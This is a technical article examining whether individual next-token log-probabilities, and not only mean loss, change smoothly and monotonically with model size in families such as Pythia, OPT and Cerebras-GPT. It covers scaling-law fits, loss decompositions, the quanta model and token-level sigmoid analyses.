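# Do next-token log-probabilities change smoothly and monotonically with model size within one model family?

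## What is being measured, and what would count as smooth and monotonic?

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers often build such a model in several sizes and release the set as a family. They measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Within a family, the probability that models give, on average, to the text people actually wrote rises very regularly with size. But an average over millions of predictions can change regularly even when the individual predictions do not. The open question is whether the regularity also holds for one word at one place in one text, for the wrong continuations as well as the right one, and for the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

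### From scores to log-probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A token instance is a token at a particular place in a text, which the model has to predict from everything before it.

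The network compresses the preceding text into a list of numbers, a vector h. Every token v in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the inner product of that vector with h is the token's logit, z(v). A logit can be any real number. The model converts logits to probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

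Taking natural logarithms gives the log-probability:

log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp z(u).

Log-probabilities are measured in nats. The log-probability is −0.69 nats for a probability of one half and −4.61 for one in a hundred. The token loss is minus the log-probability of the token that came next, so lower is better, and the mean loss is its average over a large body of text. Training lowers the mean loss but does not require the loss on any given token instance to fall.

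Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their total by the same factor, exp c. Training therefore does not favor one constant over another, and two models may end up with quite different ones. In an invented example with a three-token vocabulary, a small model assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A larger model assigns the same tokens logits of 12, 11.5 and 10. The leading token's logit is ten higher in the larger model, but its probability falls to 0.57 because its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

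Unlike the raw logit, that lead can be compared between the two models. Plotting logits against model size requires first removing the constant, for example by subtracting the mean logit or the logit of a reference token, and a claim that logits change linearly with the logarithm of size depends on which of these was subtracted. Log-probabilities avoid this problem, but the second term of the formula contains every other token's logit, so a token's log-probability can fall just because another token's logit rose.

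In any context, each model's probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, so they cannot all rise with model size. Unless two models assign identical probabilities, at least one token becomes more probable from one size to the next and at least one becomes less probable. Sensible versions of the question are therefore about a particular token, usually the one that came next, sometimes a specified wrong answer.

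Even the token that actually came next can lose probability as a model improves. Suppose a certain word follows a context 2% of the time, and group all other continuations together. A small model gives the word 5%, and a better one gives it the correct 2%. The expected loss in that context falls from 0.110 to 0.098 nats, but the token loss when the word does appear rises from 3.00 to 3.91. An improving model should therefore get worse on some token instances, those where the writer did something unusual.

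### What a family holds fixed

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a scaled model family as a set of models that differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. Published families come close to this, but the exceptions matter when studying a single token.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the cleanest of the widely used model families. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes from 70 million (70M) to 12 billion (12B) parameters on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, in batches of about two million tokens. However, the peak learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters, falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Depth and width also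 don't always increase together. The 1B model has 16 layers and the 410M model has 24, but the 1B model's layers are twice as wide. According to EleutherAI's project notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the 1B model was also the only one trained in a different number format, because its loss had spiked irrecoverably in the usual one.

Studies of Pythia also do not all use the same models. In the preliminary release, three sizes were trained with batches twice as large as the rest, and the two largest followed a different learning-rate schedule. Biderman and colleagues retrained the suite to remove these differences and replaced the public files in spring 2023. They also trained a second copy of the family on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, but the 2.8B model in that copy may have been trained on the ordinary Pile. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a personal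 write-up, reports restarting training of this "deduplicated" model from its released starting point and, in every comparison, getting slightly closer to the published weights with the ordinary Pile. The margins are tiny, and the write-up calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. It also found that the public files of the ordinary 2.8B model were corrupt and held weights nearly or exactly identical to the deduplicated model's. EleutherAI was repairing them, but a size curve drawn from the faulty files has the wrong model at one of its eight points.

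The sizes in Pythia's model names count all parameters, including the tables of token vectors at the input and output. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving those tables out for most analyses. The choice makes little difference for the 12B model, but the 70M model has only 19 million parameters outside the tables. From the 70M to the 160M model, the total count grows by a factor of 2.3, and the count without the tables grows by a factor of 4.5. Switching counts cannot create or remove a reversal (a step to a larger model at which a quantity moves against its overall trend), because the models stay in the same order, but it can easily turn a straight line into a curve when the quantity is plotted against size.

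Meta's OPT family covers a wider range of sizes, but its training was less uniform. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists nine sizes from 125M to 175B, trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from a corpus of about 180 billion, so much of the text was repeated. Batch size rises from half a million tokens for the two smallest models to four million at 13B and 30B, then falls to two million at 66B and 175B. During the 175B run, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. According to *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), the released 350M model applies a normalising step after the attention block, whereas that paper's experiments apply it before the block at every size. Anyone who finds a kink at 350M or 175B would therefore need to rule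 out training and architecture differences before attributing it to model size.

Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models, from 111M to 13B parameters, on the Pile. They gave each about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model was trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion, so the curves across model size show the combined effect of more parameters and more text.

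The three families also differ in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OPT and Cerebras-GPT use the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, while Pythia uses one built on the Pile. Different tokenizers can split the same sentence in different places, so a token instance in one family may have no counterpart in another. This is the main reason for comparing models within a family.

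### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters, training tokens and total compute are three separate axes along which a model can grow, and compute is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. The formula that Choshen and colleagues fit to mean loss keeps the first two apart:

loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (tokens)^β,

where E is a floor and the other letters are constants estimated for each family. In Pythia the token term is the same for every size, so the curve can only sink towards E plus that constant. In Cerebras-GPT both terms shrink. The published losses show the difference. From 410M to 12B, a 29-fold increase, Pythia's mean loss falls from 1.971 to 1.582 nats, or 0.39. From 590M to 13B, a 22-fold increase, Cerebras-GPT's falls from 2.181 to 1.572, or 0.61.

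Dey and colleagues' figures, which they converted to a common vocabulary, also allow a comparison at equal compute. Pythia 410M and Cerebras-GPT 2.7B each took about 1.1 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, but the larger model has a lower loss (1.834 against 1.971) despite being trained on far fewer tokens. Pythia 2.8B is about the same size as that Cerebras model but was trained on more than five times as much text, and its loss is 1.720. The two families also differ in architecture, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of any one factor, but they are large enough to show that neither parameter count nor compute alone determines the loss.

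Even within one model family, loss falls at different rates with model size and with training steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the mean loss of the six smallest Pythia models they tested falls as a power law in parameter count, with an exponent of 0.083. Within single training runs, the exponent for training steps was between 0.037 and 0.06. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5.6%, and doubling the steps cuts it by between 2.5% and 4%.

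The case for carrying a result over from one axis to another is even weaker for single tokens. Many of the detailed studies follow tokens through training, because one run yields dozens of checkpoints while a family has only a handful of sizes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, are unusual in running separate experiments for training steps, quantity of data and model size. Their model-size experiment has 60 variants, equivalent to about 400M to 6B parameters, all trained on 10 billion tokens. However, they tuned the architecture and training settings for each, so the experiment shows the best loss achievable at each size rather than the effect of size under one fixed recipe.

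### Tests for a handful of points

A curve of log-probability against model size is monotonic if it never changes direction. It is smooth if it has no sudden jumps, so we can use the values at nearby sizes to predict those between them and just beyond. A curve can have either property without the other. Most families have between six and ten sizes, so every test relies on very few points.

The simplest measure of monotonicity is the number of reversals. The mean loss of the deduplicated Pythia models falls at six of the seven steps in model size and rises at one, from 1.858 at 1B to 1.889 at 1.4B. This measure ignores the magnitude of each reversal, so one of 0.001 nats counts as much as one of 3 nats. With many tokens, some curves will also be monotonic by chance. Seven values in random order have a 1 in 2,520 chance of consistently rising or consistently falling. Michaud and colleagues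 evaluated seven Pythia models on about 10 million token instances, so random ordering alone would produce about 4,000 perfectly monotonic curves.

Rank correlation is a less strict test. It ranks the models by size and by the measured value, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (the value always falls with size) to 1 (it always rises). Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of sizes and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The deduplicated Pythia losses, in which one pair of neighbours is out of order, score −0.98. Like the count of reversals, rank correlation tests only monotonicity, so a curve that jumps by five nats in a single step can still score 1.

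Researchers usually test smoothness by fitting a curve and measuring the remaining error, so the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Wang and colleagues fit each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped step with four parameters for the height of the drop, its position, its steepness and the final level. With six model sizes, that leaves only two degrees of freedom to test the fit, so a small error is weak evidence of smoothness. A sigmoid can also be so steep that it is effectively a jump, and a good fit then shows an abrupt change. A straight line against the logarithm of model size is a stricter test because it has only two parameters.

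The hardest test is to fit a curve to the smaller models and use it to predict the loss of the largest. Dey and colleagues did this for mean loss and came within 0.5% at 13B. Choshen and colleagues repeated the test on many model families and regard an error of about 4% as the best one can typically expect. That error is larger than the whole improvement from Pythia 6.9B to 12B, which is 2.7%. For single tokens, it is safer to report errors in nats than as percentages, because many tokens have losses close to zero, where a change from 0.002 to 0.001 nats halves the loss but is negligible.

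The invented log-probabilities below show how the tests can give conflicting results. Each row is one token instance in a family of six models, each twice the size of the one before. The fit error is the root-mean-square distance, in nats, from a straight line fitted to all six points. The last column is the prediction error at 3.2B for a line fitted to only the five smaller models.

| Token | 100M | 200M | 400M | 800M | 1.6B | 3.2B | Reversals | Rank correlation | Fit error | Held-out miss |
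|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *river* | −3.00 | −2.60 | −2.70 | −2.10 | −1.90 | −1.60 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| *seven* | −6.00 | −5.90 | −5.80 | −5.70 | −5.60 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 4.50 |
| *again* | −2.00 | −2.55 | −2.90 | −3.05 | −3.00 | −2.75 | 2 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

*River* fails a strict test of monotonicity, but the line predicts the largest model almost exactly. *Seven* is perfectly monotonic and its first five points lie exactly on a line, but that line misses the sixth by 4.5 nats. *Again* falls, levels off and starts to rise, so it is not monotonic, and the straight line does poorly. Its points lie exactly on a parabola, however, so a parabola fitted to the five smaller models predicts the sixth with no error. Whether *again* counts as smooth depends on whether the analyst had a reason to try a parabola before seeing the data.

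None of these tests can separate a real feature of the curve from seed noise, the variation between training runs that use the same recipe and model size but start from different random choices. *River*'s one reversal, a tenth of a nat, might vanish in a second run. Michaud and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sharp drops they found in some Pythia tokens, because they had only one run at each size. EleutherAI has since trained nine more runs at each of five small sizes, up to 410M. Above 410M, most size curves still have only one model per point.

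## How regular is the average over all tokens?

The usual description of how mean loss depends on model size is a power law. In its simplest form,

L = A / N^α,

where L is the mean loss, N is the number of parameters, and A and the exponent α are constants estimated for each family. Taking logarithms turns this into log L = log A − α log N, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Every doubling of the model cuts the loss by the same percentage.

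A second version adds a floor, E:

L = E + A / N^α.

When the fit includes a floor, E, only the loss above E shrinks by a fixed percentage with each doubling of model size. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Some of this loss is unavoidable because no model can predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer picked. In Pythia, the fitted floor also includes a constant amount of loss caused by limited training text.

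### Straight lines and floors

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the version without a floor and found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters. With that exponent, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The law mattered because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones.

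*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* gives an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, close to Kaplan's, but the fit leaves out one of the seven models tested, Pythia 6.9B, which departed from the line.

One possible reason is that the line should have been a curve. If a family follows the law with a floor, its apparent exponent (the steepness of log L against log N) at any size is

α × (L − E) / L.

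When half of the loss lies above the floor, the apparent exponent is half the true one, and it keeps falling as models grow. In the Pythia losses published by Dey and colleagues, the apparent exponent falls from about 0.07 between 410M and 2.8B parameters to just under 0.06 between 2.8B and 12B.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted Michaud and colleagues' data on six Pythia models with and without a floor. Including the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. An extra constant always improves a fit, but a useless one would lower the squared error of a six-point fit by only about a quarter on average. So the floor is probably real, although six points are too few to determine its height precisely.

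Training differences are another possible reason for an off-trend model. The two largest models in Pythia's preliminary release had their own learning-rate schedule, which could have affected the results if Michaud and colleagues measured that release. In another model family, *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the loss curves of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, provided training settings change consistently with size. One 1.8B run departed from that curve, which revealed a numerical fault.

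The floor matters most when predicting larger models, because a straight line keeps falling where the real curve flattens. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses a method that allows for a floor. Its average error on held-out data was 5.89% for Pythia and 10.22% for the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

Researchers agree less about the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that it should be one third. They treat one part of the loss as inversely proportional to a model's width and another as inversely proportional to its depth. Parameter count grows roughly as width squared times depth, so when width and depth are balanced to minimize loss, the sum of the two parts is inversely proportional to the cube root of parameter count. They found Pythia consistent with this after leaving out the two smallest models,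 but they fixed the exponents in advance and acknowledge that the family covers a limited range of sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the results for a much larger set of models, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, and got an exponent of 0.35.

Published exponents thus range from about 0.08 to 0.35, although the curves all look regular. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted constants change with the range of sizes included. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters with rigorous tuning, but it also advises caution in extrapolating. The evidence that the mean changes regularly is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

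### Separating rank from probability

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* that the mean loss, also called cross-entropy, looks regular only because one of its components is regular. They start from the rank-based error, e, which is the number of tokens in the vocabulary to which the model gives a higher probability than the correct one. If the correct token ranks first, e is 0; if it ranks fifth, e is 4. Since e depends only on the order of the logits, adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by the same positive factor doesn't change it.

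The split of the mean loss then takes three steps:

1. Sort all token instances into groups by their value of e. Let p(e) be the share of instances in each group and Q(e) the geometric mean of the probabilities that the right tokens in the group received. Because log Q(e) is the group's average log-probability, the mean loss is exactly −Σ p(e) log Q(e).
2. Add up the Q(e) to get a total, C, and divide each by it, so that q(e) = Q(e) / C sums to one. The mean loss becomes −Σ p(e) log q(e) − log C.
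3. Split the first term by adding and subtracting Σ p(e) log p(e).

The result is

L = −Σ p(e) log p(e) + Σ p(e) log [p(e) / q(e)] − log C.

The first term, error-entropy, measures how spread out the right token's rank is. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between how often each rank occurs and the relative probability that right tokens receive at that rank. The third is the negative of the confidence term, log C. Log C is large when the model gives little probability to tokens ranked below the right one.

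In an invented example, the right token ranks first in 60% of instances, second in 30% and third in 10%, with typical probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 at those ranks. The mean loss is 1.089 nats, of which error-entropy accounts for 0.898 nats, self-alignment for 0.028 and confidence for 0.163.

The split is an identity, so it holds for any model and any text. Yan and colleagues describe error-entropy as the component closest to accuracy, but it tracks accuracy only because trained models usually rank the right token near the top. A model that always ranked the right token third would have an error-entropy of zero and an accuracy of zero.

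Yan and colleagues tested which component scales by evaluating 32 models on samples of Wikipedia, the web corpus C4 and the GitHub code in the Pile. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity against the logarithm of model size, with no floor. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Corpus | Family | Cross-entropy | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
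|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Qwen | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.298 |
| Wikipedia | Pythia | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.019 | 0.812 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.721 | 0.652 |
| Wikipedia | All models | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.355 | 0.020 |
| C4 | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.849 | 0.484 |
| C4 | Pythia | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.308 | 0.837 |
| C4 | GPT-2 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.336 | 0.944 |
| C4 | All models | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.219 | 0.049 |
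| GitHub | Qwen | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.137 |
| GitHub | Pythia | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.076 | 0.697 |
| GitHub | GPT-2 | 0.072 | 0.926 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| GitHub | All models | 0.674 | 0.723 | 0.323 | 0.020 |

Error-entropy fits better than cross-entropy in seven of the nine single-family comparisons, but usually by very little. The two exceptions are Pythia and GPT-2 on C4. The only large gap is for GPT-2 on code, where the line explains 7% of the variation in cross-entropy and 93% of the variation in error-entropy. Larger models would produce this pattern if they ranked the candidate tokens better but were overconfident on unfamiliar text, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. GPT-2 was trained mostly on web pages, so code may well count as unfamiliar. But the fit includes at most five models, so a single outlier could also explain the poor fit to cross-entropy.

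Pythia's poor result on code is harder to explain, because code was part of its training data. Switching from probability to rank only raises R² from 0.71 to 0.73. Some of the scatter may come from fitting a straight line to a curved trend, since these Pythia models range from about 1 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. Even within one family, the mean loss on one kind of text can be much less regular than the mean over a broad mixture.

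The table also weakens the claim that only error-entropy scales. Self-alignment follows a line closely for Qwen on all three corpora, and confidence does so for GPT-2 on C4. But neither component is consistent across families. Self-alignment fits poorly for Pythia on every corpus and for GPT-2 on two of the three, and confidence fits poorly for Qwen on all three. The pooled rows are weaker evidence because they mix models that differ in training text, tokenizer and recipe as well as size.

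*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same group at Tsinghua University, tests rank more directly. It measures how often the right token is among a model's top k predictions, using 24 models from four families. Minus the logarithm of that share falls as a power law in model size, with an R² of about 0.99 for k between 1 and 100, which the paper describes as comparable to the fit for cross-entropy. The law breaks down when k is 20,000 or 30,000, where nearly every right token is in the top k and a few unusual cases determine the result. Together, the two studies suggest that rank scales at least as regularly as probability on ordinary text, and perhaps more regularly on unfamiliar text, though the evidence for unfamiliar text comes from a single family on a single corpus.

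### Does the law fail at large sizes?

Yan and colleagues claim more broadly that the cross-entropy law breaks down for very large models. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but a declining share in larger ones, so they argue that the components that do not scale gradually come to dominate the loss. They cite the constant OpenAI added to its formula for GPT-4 as a sign of the slowdown. But the constant only sets a floor on the loss, and any curve with a floor flattens on logarithmic axes even when it follows its formula exactly.

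A much larger model shows the difference. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for any one token, after a series of smaller models. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote the company's law for the series, where C is training compute in arithmetic operations:

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^−0.177.

Training MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. At that budget the formula gives a loss of about 0.80, most of which is the irreducible floor. The apparent exponent drops from 0.067 at 10²² operations to 0.024, so a straight line fitted to the small models on a log-log plot would predict far too low a loss.

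Bu and colleagues combined this law with a model of how loss falls during training, which they fitted to the smaller models and to the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints. Their forecast extrapolated about 130-fold in compute and came within 0.3% of the final loss. Much of that loss is an irreducible floor, but the error is still small, at about 2% of the part that can shrink. Parameters and training text grew together in this series, so the result supports a regular curve against compute but is weaker evidence about size alone.

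At smaller scales, Bu and colleagues examined ten models from 10M to 1B parameters, all trained on the same corpus with 100 tokens per parameter. Power laws fit the final loss with R² values between 0.995 and 0.9997 on 11 validation sets. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) found that a Chinchilla-type formula overestimated the loss at about 1 billion parameters, whereas a slowdown would have made it underestimate the loss.

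Some evidence points towards a slowdown. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives losses for one recipe at four compute budgets, each labelled as ten times the last. Loss on unseen research papers, measured in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.527 to 0.463, 0.407 and 0.383. The second drop is slightly smaller than the first, but the third is less than half the second. The results for code and mathematics show the same pattern. A floor would also make successive drops shrink, but by a constant ratio. Four points are too few to tell whether the trend changed or one run did slightly worse than expected.

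Yan and colleagues are therefore right that a straight line does not fit large models. There is little support so far for the stronger claim that mean loss stops following any simple curve, and the MAI-Base-2 forecast is good evidence against it.

### From the mean to a single token

Even a perfectly regular mean puts almost no constraint on a single token instance. In an average over 10 million instances, a 5-nat change in one of them moves the mean by half a millionth of a nat. That token's log-probability could therefore change with model size in any way without visibly affecting the mean.

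Tokens also contribute very unequally to the mean loss. Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero are by far the most common in Pythia, and more common in larger models, but add little to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats), so its regularity is mostly a property of these harder tokens.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel in the mean. From Pythia 6.9B to 12B, the mean loss falls by 0.044 nats. If 55% of token instances improved by 0.4 nats and the other 45% worsened by 0.4, the mean would fall by 0.04. Sudden drops can also average out if they happen at different model sizes for different tokens. Michaud and colleagues' theory explains the smooth curve this way. The mean would also fall by 0.04 nats if every token improved by that amount, so only measurements of individual tokens can distinguish these cases.

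## Does a single token follow the same smooth curve?

The loss on a single token instance usually falls in uneven steps as models grow, and its curve can look nothing like the smooth curve for the mean. Two studies have followed large numbers of individual tokens across model sizes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* found that most tokens improve at several sizes in the Pythia family, while some improve in a single jump. Wang and colleagues describe the typical token as improving once, over a narrow range of sizes. Both studies attribute the smooth mean to different tokens improving at different sizes.

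### Token curves in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the token tables, a 340-fold range. They took the 10 million token instances from the Pile's test set.

In the simplest kind of stepwise learning, a token has one loss while the model cannot predict it and a lower one once it can. If all tokens shared the same two values, a histogram of token losses would have two peaks, and larger models would have more tokens in the low-loss peak and fewer in the high-loss one. Larger Pythia models do have more tokens near zero loss, but Michaud and colleagues found no second peak. The starting and final losses must therefore differ between tokens, or tokens must improve in more than one step, or both.

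Loss on individual tokens changed with model size in many different ways. For some tokens, it stayed high and then dropped at one particular size. More typically, it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics for these patterns, calling a token monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on many skills that models acquire one after another as they get larger. They treat the distinction as a spectrum, and their published plots show its extremes.

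The claim that most tokens improve at several sizes comes from inspecting many curves, not from counting how many meet a fixed threshold. Neighboring Pythia models differ in size by a factor of 2.6 on average, so a loss that falls gradually between two of them looks the same as one that drops suddenly. An abrupt curve therefore shows only that the loss changed somewhere within a two- or threefold range of sizes.

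### How separate skills can add up to a power law

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quanta model to explain how a single token's log-probability could change abruptly while the mean changes smoothly. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. They assume that prediction depends on many quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network learns more of the same ranked list. Finally, they assume that how often predicting text requires a quantum falls as a power law in the quantum's rank.

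The power law in the mean then follows in four steps:

1. Number the quanta from the most to the least used. Quantum k is needed for a share p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z of token instances, where Z is the constant that makes the shares add up to one.
2. Suppose that the average loss on the instances that need a quantum is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta has a mean loss of a + (b − a) × S(n), where S(n) is the sum of p(k) over all the quanta it still lacks.
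3. Replacing that sum with an integral gives S(n) ≈ n^−α / (αZ), which is a power law in n.
4. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for n = N / C of them. The mean loss is then a plus a term proportional to N^−α.

This is the power law from the previous section, with *a* as its floor. The exponent for model size comes directly from the statistics of the text.

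With Pythia's exponent of 0.083, the most common quantum would serve about 8% of token instances. The first 2,400 quanta would cover half, and covering three quarters would take about 10 million. The steps in the mean loss also soon become tiny. The 2,400th quantum affects about one token instance in 58,000, so even if learning it cut the loss on those instances by 4 nats, the mean would fall by only 0.00007 nats.

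The result changes little if quanta have different losses before and after they are learned. Michaud and colleagues also considered a version where rarer quanta start from a higher loss and learning one brings the loss to zero. This adds to the power law a logarithmic correction that becomes unimportant as n grows. In another version, learning a quantum multiplies the correct token's probability by a fixed factor, and the mean loss again follows a power law above a floor.

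In the model, a quantum must lower the average loss over the instances that use it, but it need not lower the loss on every instance, so the model allows some tokens to lose probability.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in a toy problem. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The frequency of a subtask was proportional to its rank to the power −1.4. Networks succeeded at each subtask only above a rough threshold in size, while the mean loss followed a power law. The curves against network size were noisier than those against quantity of data, possibly because the random starting point influenced which subtasks a network learned. Networks of different sizes therefore followed the same list of subtasks only roughly, even though the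 problem was built to suit the theory.

For real text the evidence is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would most reduce the loss on each token. They assumed that tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one whose tokens were each the next number in a sequence, although the numbers themselves differed. The theory predicts that group size falls as rank to the power −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range allows α to be from about 0.04 to 0.44, which covers almost every exponent proposed for language models. When they tried the method on the toy problem, where the true power was −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

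The fourth step of the derivation is also doubtful for a family such as Pythia, because it treats size only as storage space. In the original quanta model, parameters and training text are separate bottlenecks, and whichever runs out first determines how many quanta a network learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces this with a formula in which both resources jointly set the number. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text, so under that formula the gain from a larger model depends on the amount of that text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts the exponent for parameters, which is the one relevant to size curves, but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. However, a correct exponent for the mean loss does not establish that single tokens improve in jumps.

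### A mean made entirely of jumps

Suppose each token's loss is constant except for a single drop of 4 nats, which occurs at a model size that differs from token to token. Suppose also that, among tokens whose loss has not yet dropped at 70M parameters, the share that still has not dropped falls as model size to the power −0.1. The table tracks these tokens across the nominal Pythia sizes.

| Parameters | Share still to drop | Share that dropped since the last size | Mean loss above its final level (nats) |
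|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 100% | – | 4.00 |
| 160M | 92.1% | 7.9% | 3.68 |
| 410M | 83.8% | 8.3% | 3.35 |
| 1B | 76.7% | 7.2% | 3.07 |
| 1.4B | 74.1% | 2.5% | 2.96 |
| 2.8B | 69.2% | 5.0% | 2.77 |
| 6.9B | 63.2% | 6.0% | 2.53 |
| 12B | 59.8% | 3.4% | 2.39 |

The mean, in the last column, follows an exact power law and falls by 6.7% with each doubling of model size. No individual token's curve resembles it. From 70M to 12B, the values for about 40% of the tokens drop, and those for the other 60% do not change.

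The mean would be the same if every token had improved gradually, by 1.61 nats in total, but individual tokens would be much easier to predict. A token's loss at the smaller sizes would then be a good guide to its loss at 12B. In the stepwise case, about one in 19 of the tokens that have not yet dropped at 6.9B drops by 4 nats at 12B, and its curve is completely flat up to that point.

Real model families improve more slowly than the example. Between 410M and 12B, the mean in the table falls by 0.96 nats, while Pythia's mean loss falls by 0.39. To produce Pythia's drop, about 40% of token instances would have to behave as in the example, assuming the rest were already learned or could not be learned at any of these sizes.

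Averages over more tokens look smoother. If the losses of individual tokens drop independently, the first step in the table lowers the mean loss of 100 tokens by 0.32 nats, give or take 0.11. For 10 million tokens, the margin shrinks to 0.0003. Losses on tokens that depend on the same skill drop together, so real averages need more tokens to be equally smooth. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports this effect in OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of text. Many single-token curves were noisy, and the familiar power law appeared only after averaging enough of them. The fit improved rapidly as more were included.

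Averaging makes the mean loss smooth, but whether the mean follows a power law depends on how the steps are spread over model sizes. If the loss dropped on the same share of tokens at each doubling of model size, the mean would fall in a straight line against the logarithm of size. A power law requires the number of tokens whose loss drops to shrink by a constant factor with each doubling. The quanta model derives this pattern from word and skill frequencies, and Wang and colleagues tried to measure it.

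### Fitting one step to every token

Wang and colleagues began with three possible explanations for the power law in the mean. It could come from the training process as a whole, from each token's loss following a power law of its own, or from different tokens being ready to learn at different points. To test the third, they fitted every token's loss with a sigmoid:

loss(x) ≈ c + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

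Here x is training steps, quantity of data or model size, depending on which is being studied. The loss starts at c + Δ, passes the halfway point at τ, and settles at c. The parameter λ sets the steepness, and the middle 80% of the drop spans 4.4 / λ. Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time, although it is a model size when x is model size.

The rate at which this curve falls is a bell-shaped bump centered on τ, which they call the learning pulse:

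rate(x) = (Δλ / 4) × sech²(λ(x − τ) / 2).

The area under the pulse equals Δ, the total drop. A token therefore contributes to the improvement of the mean only near its own learning time. Wang and colleagues used this to rebuild the mean from single tokens:

1. Fit a sigmoid to each token and record its τ.
2. Slide every pulse along the axis until its center is at zero, and average them to get a shared pulse, g.
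3. Count how many tokens have each value of τ. The result, p(τ), is the learning-time spectrum.
4. Place a copy of g at every learning time and add them up.

The last step is a convolution. It gives the rate at which the mean loss falls at x:

−dL/dx ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(x − τ) dτ.

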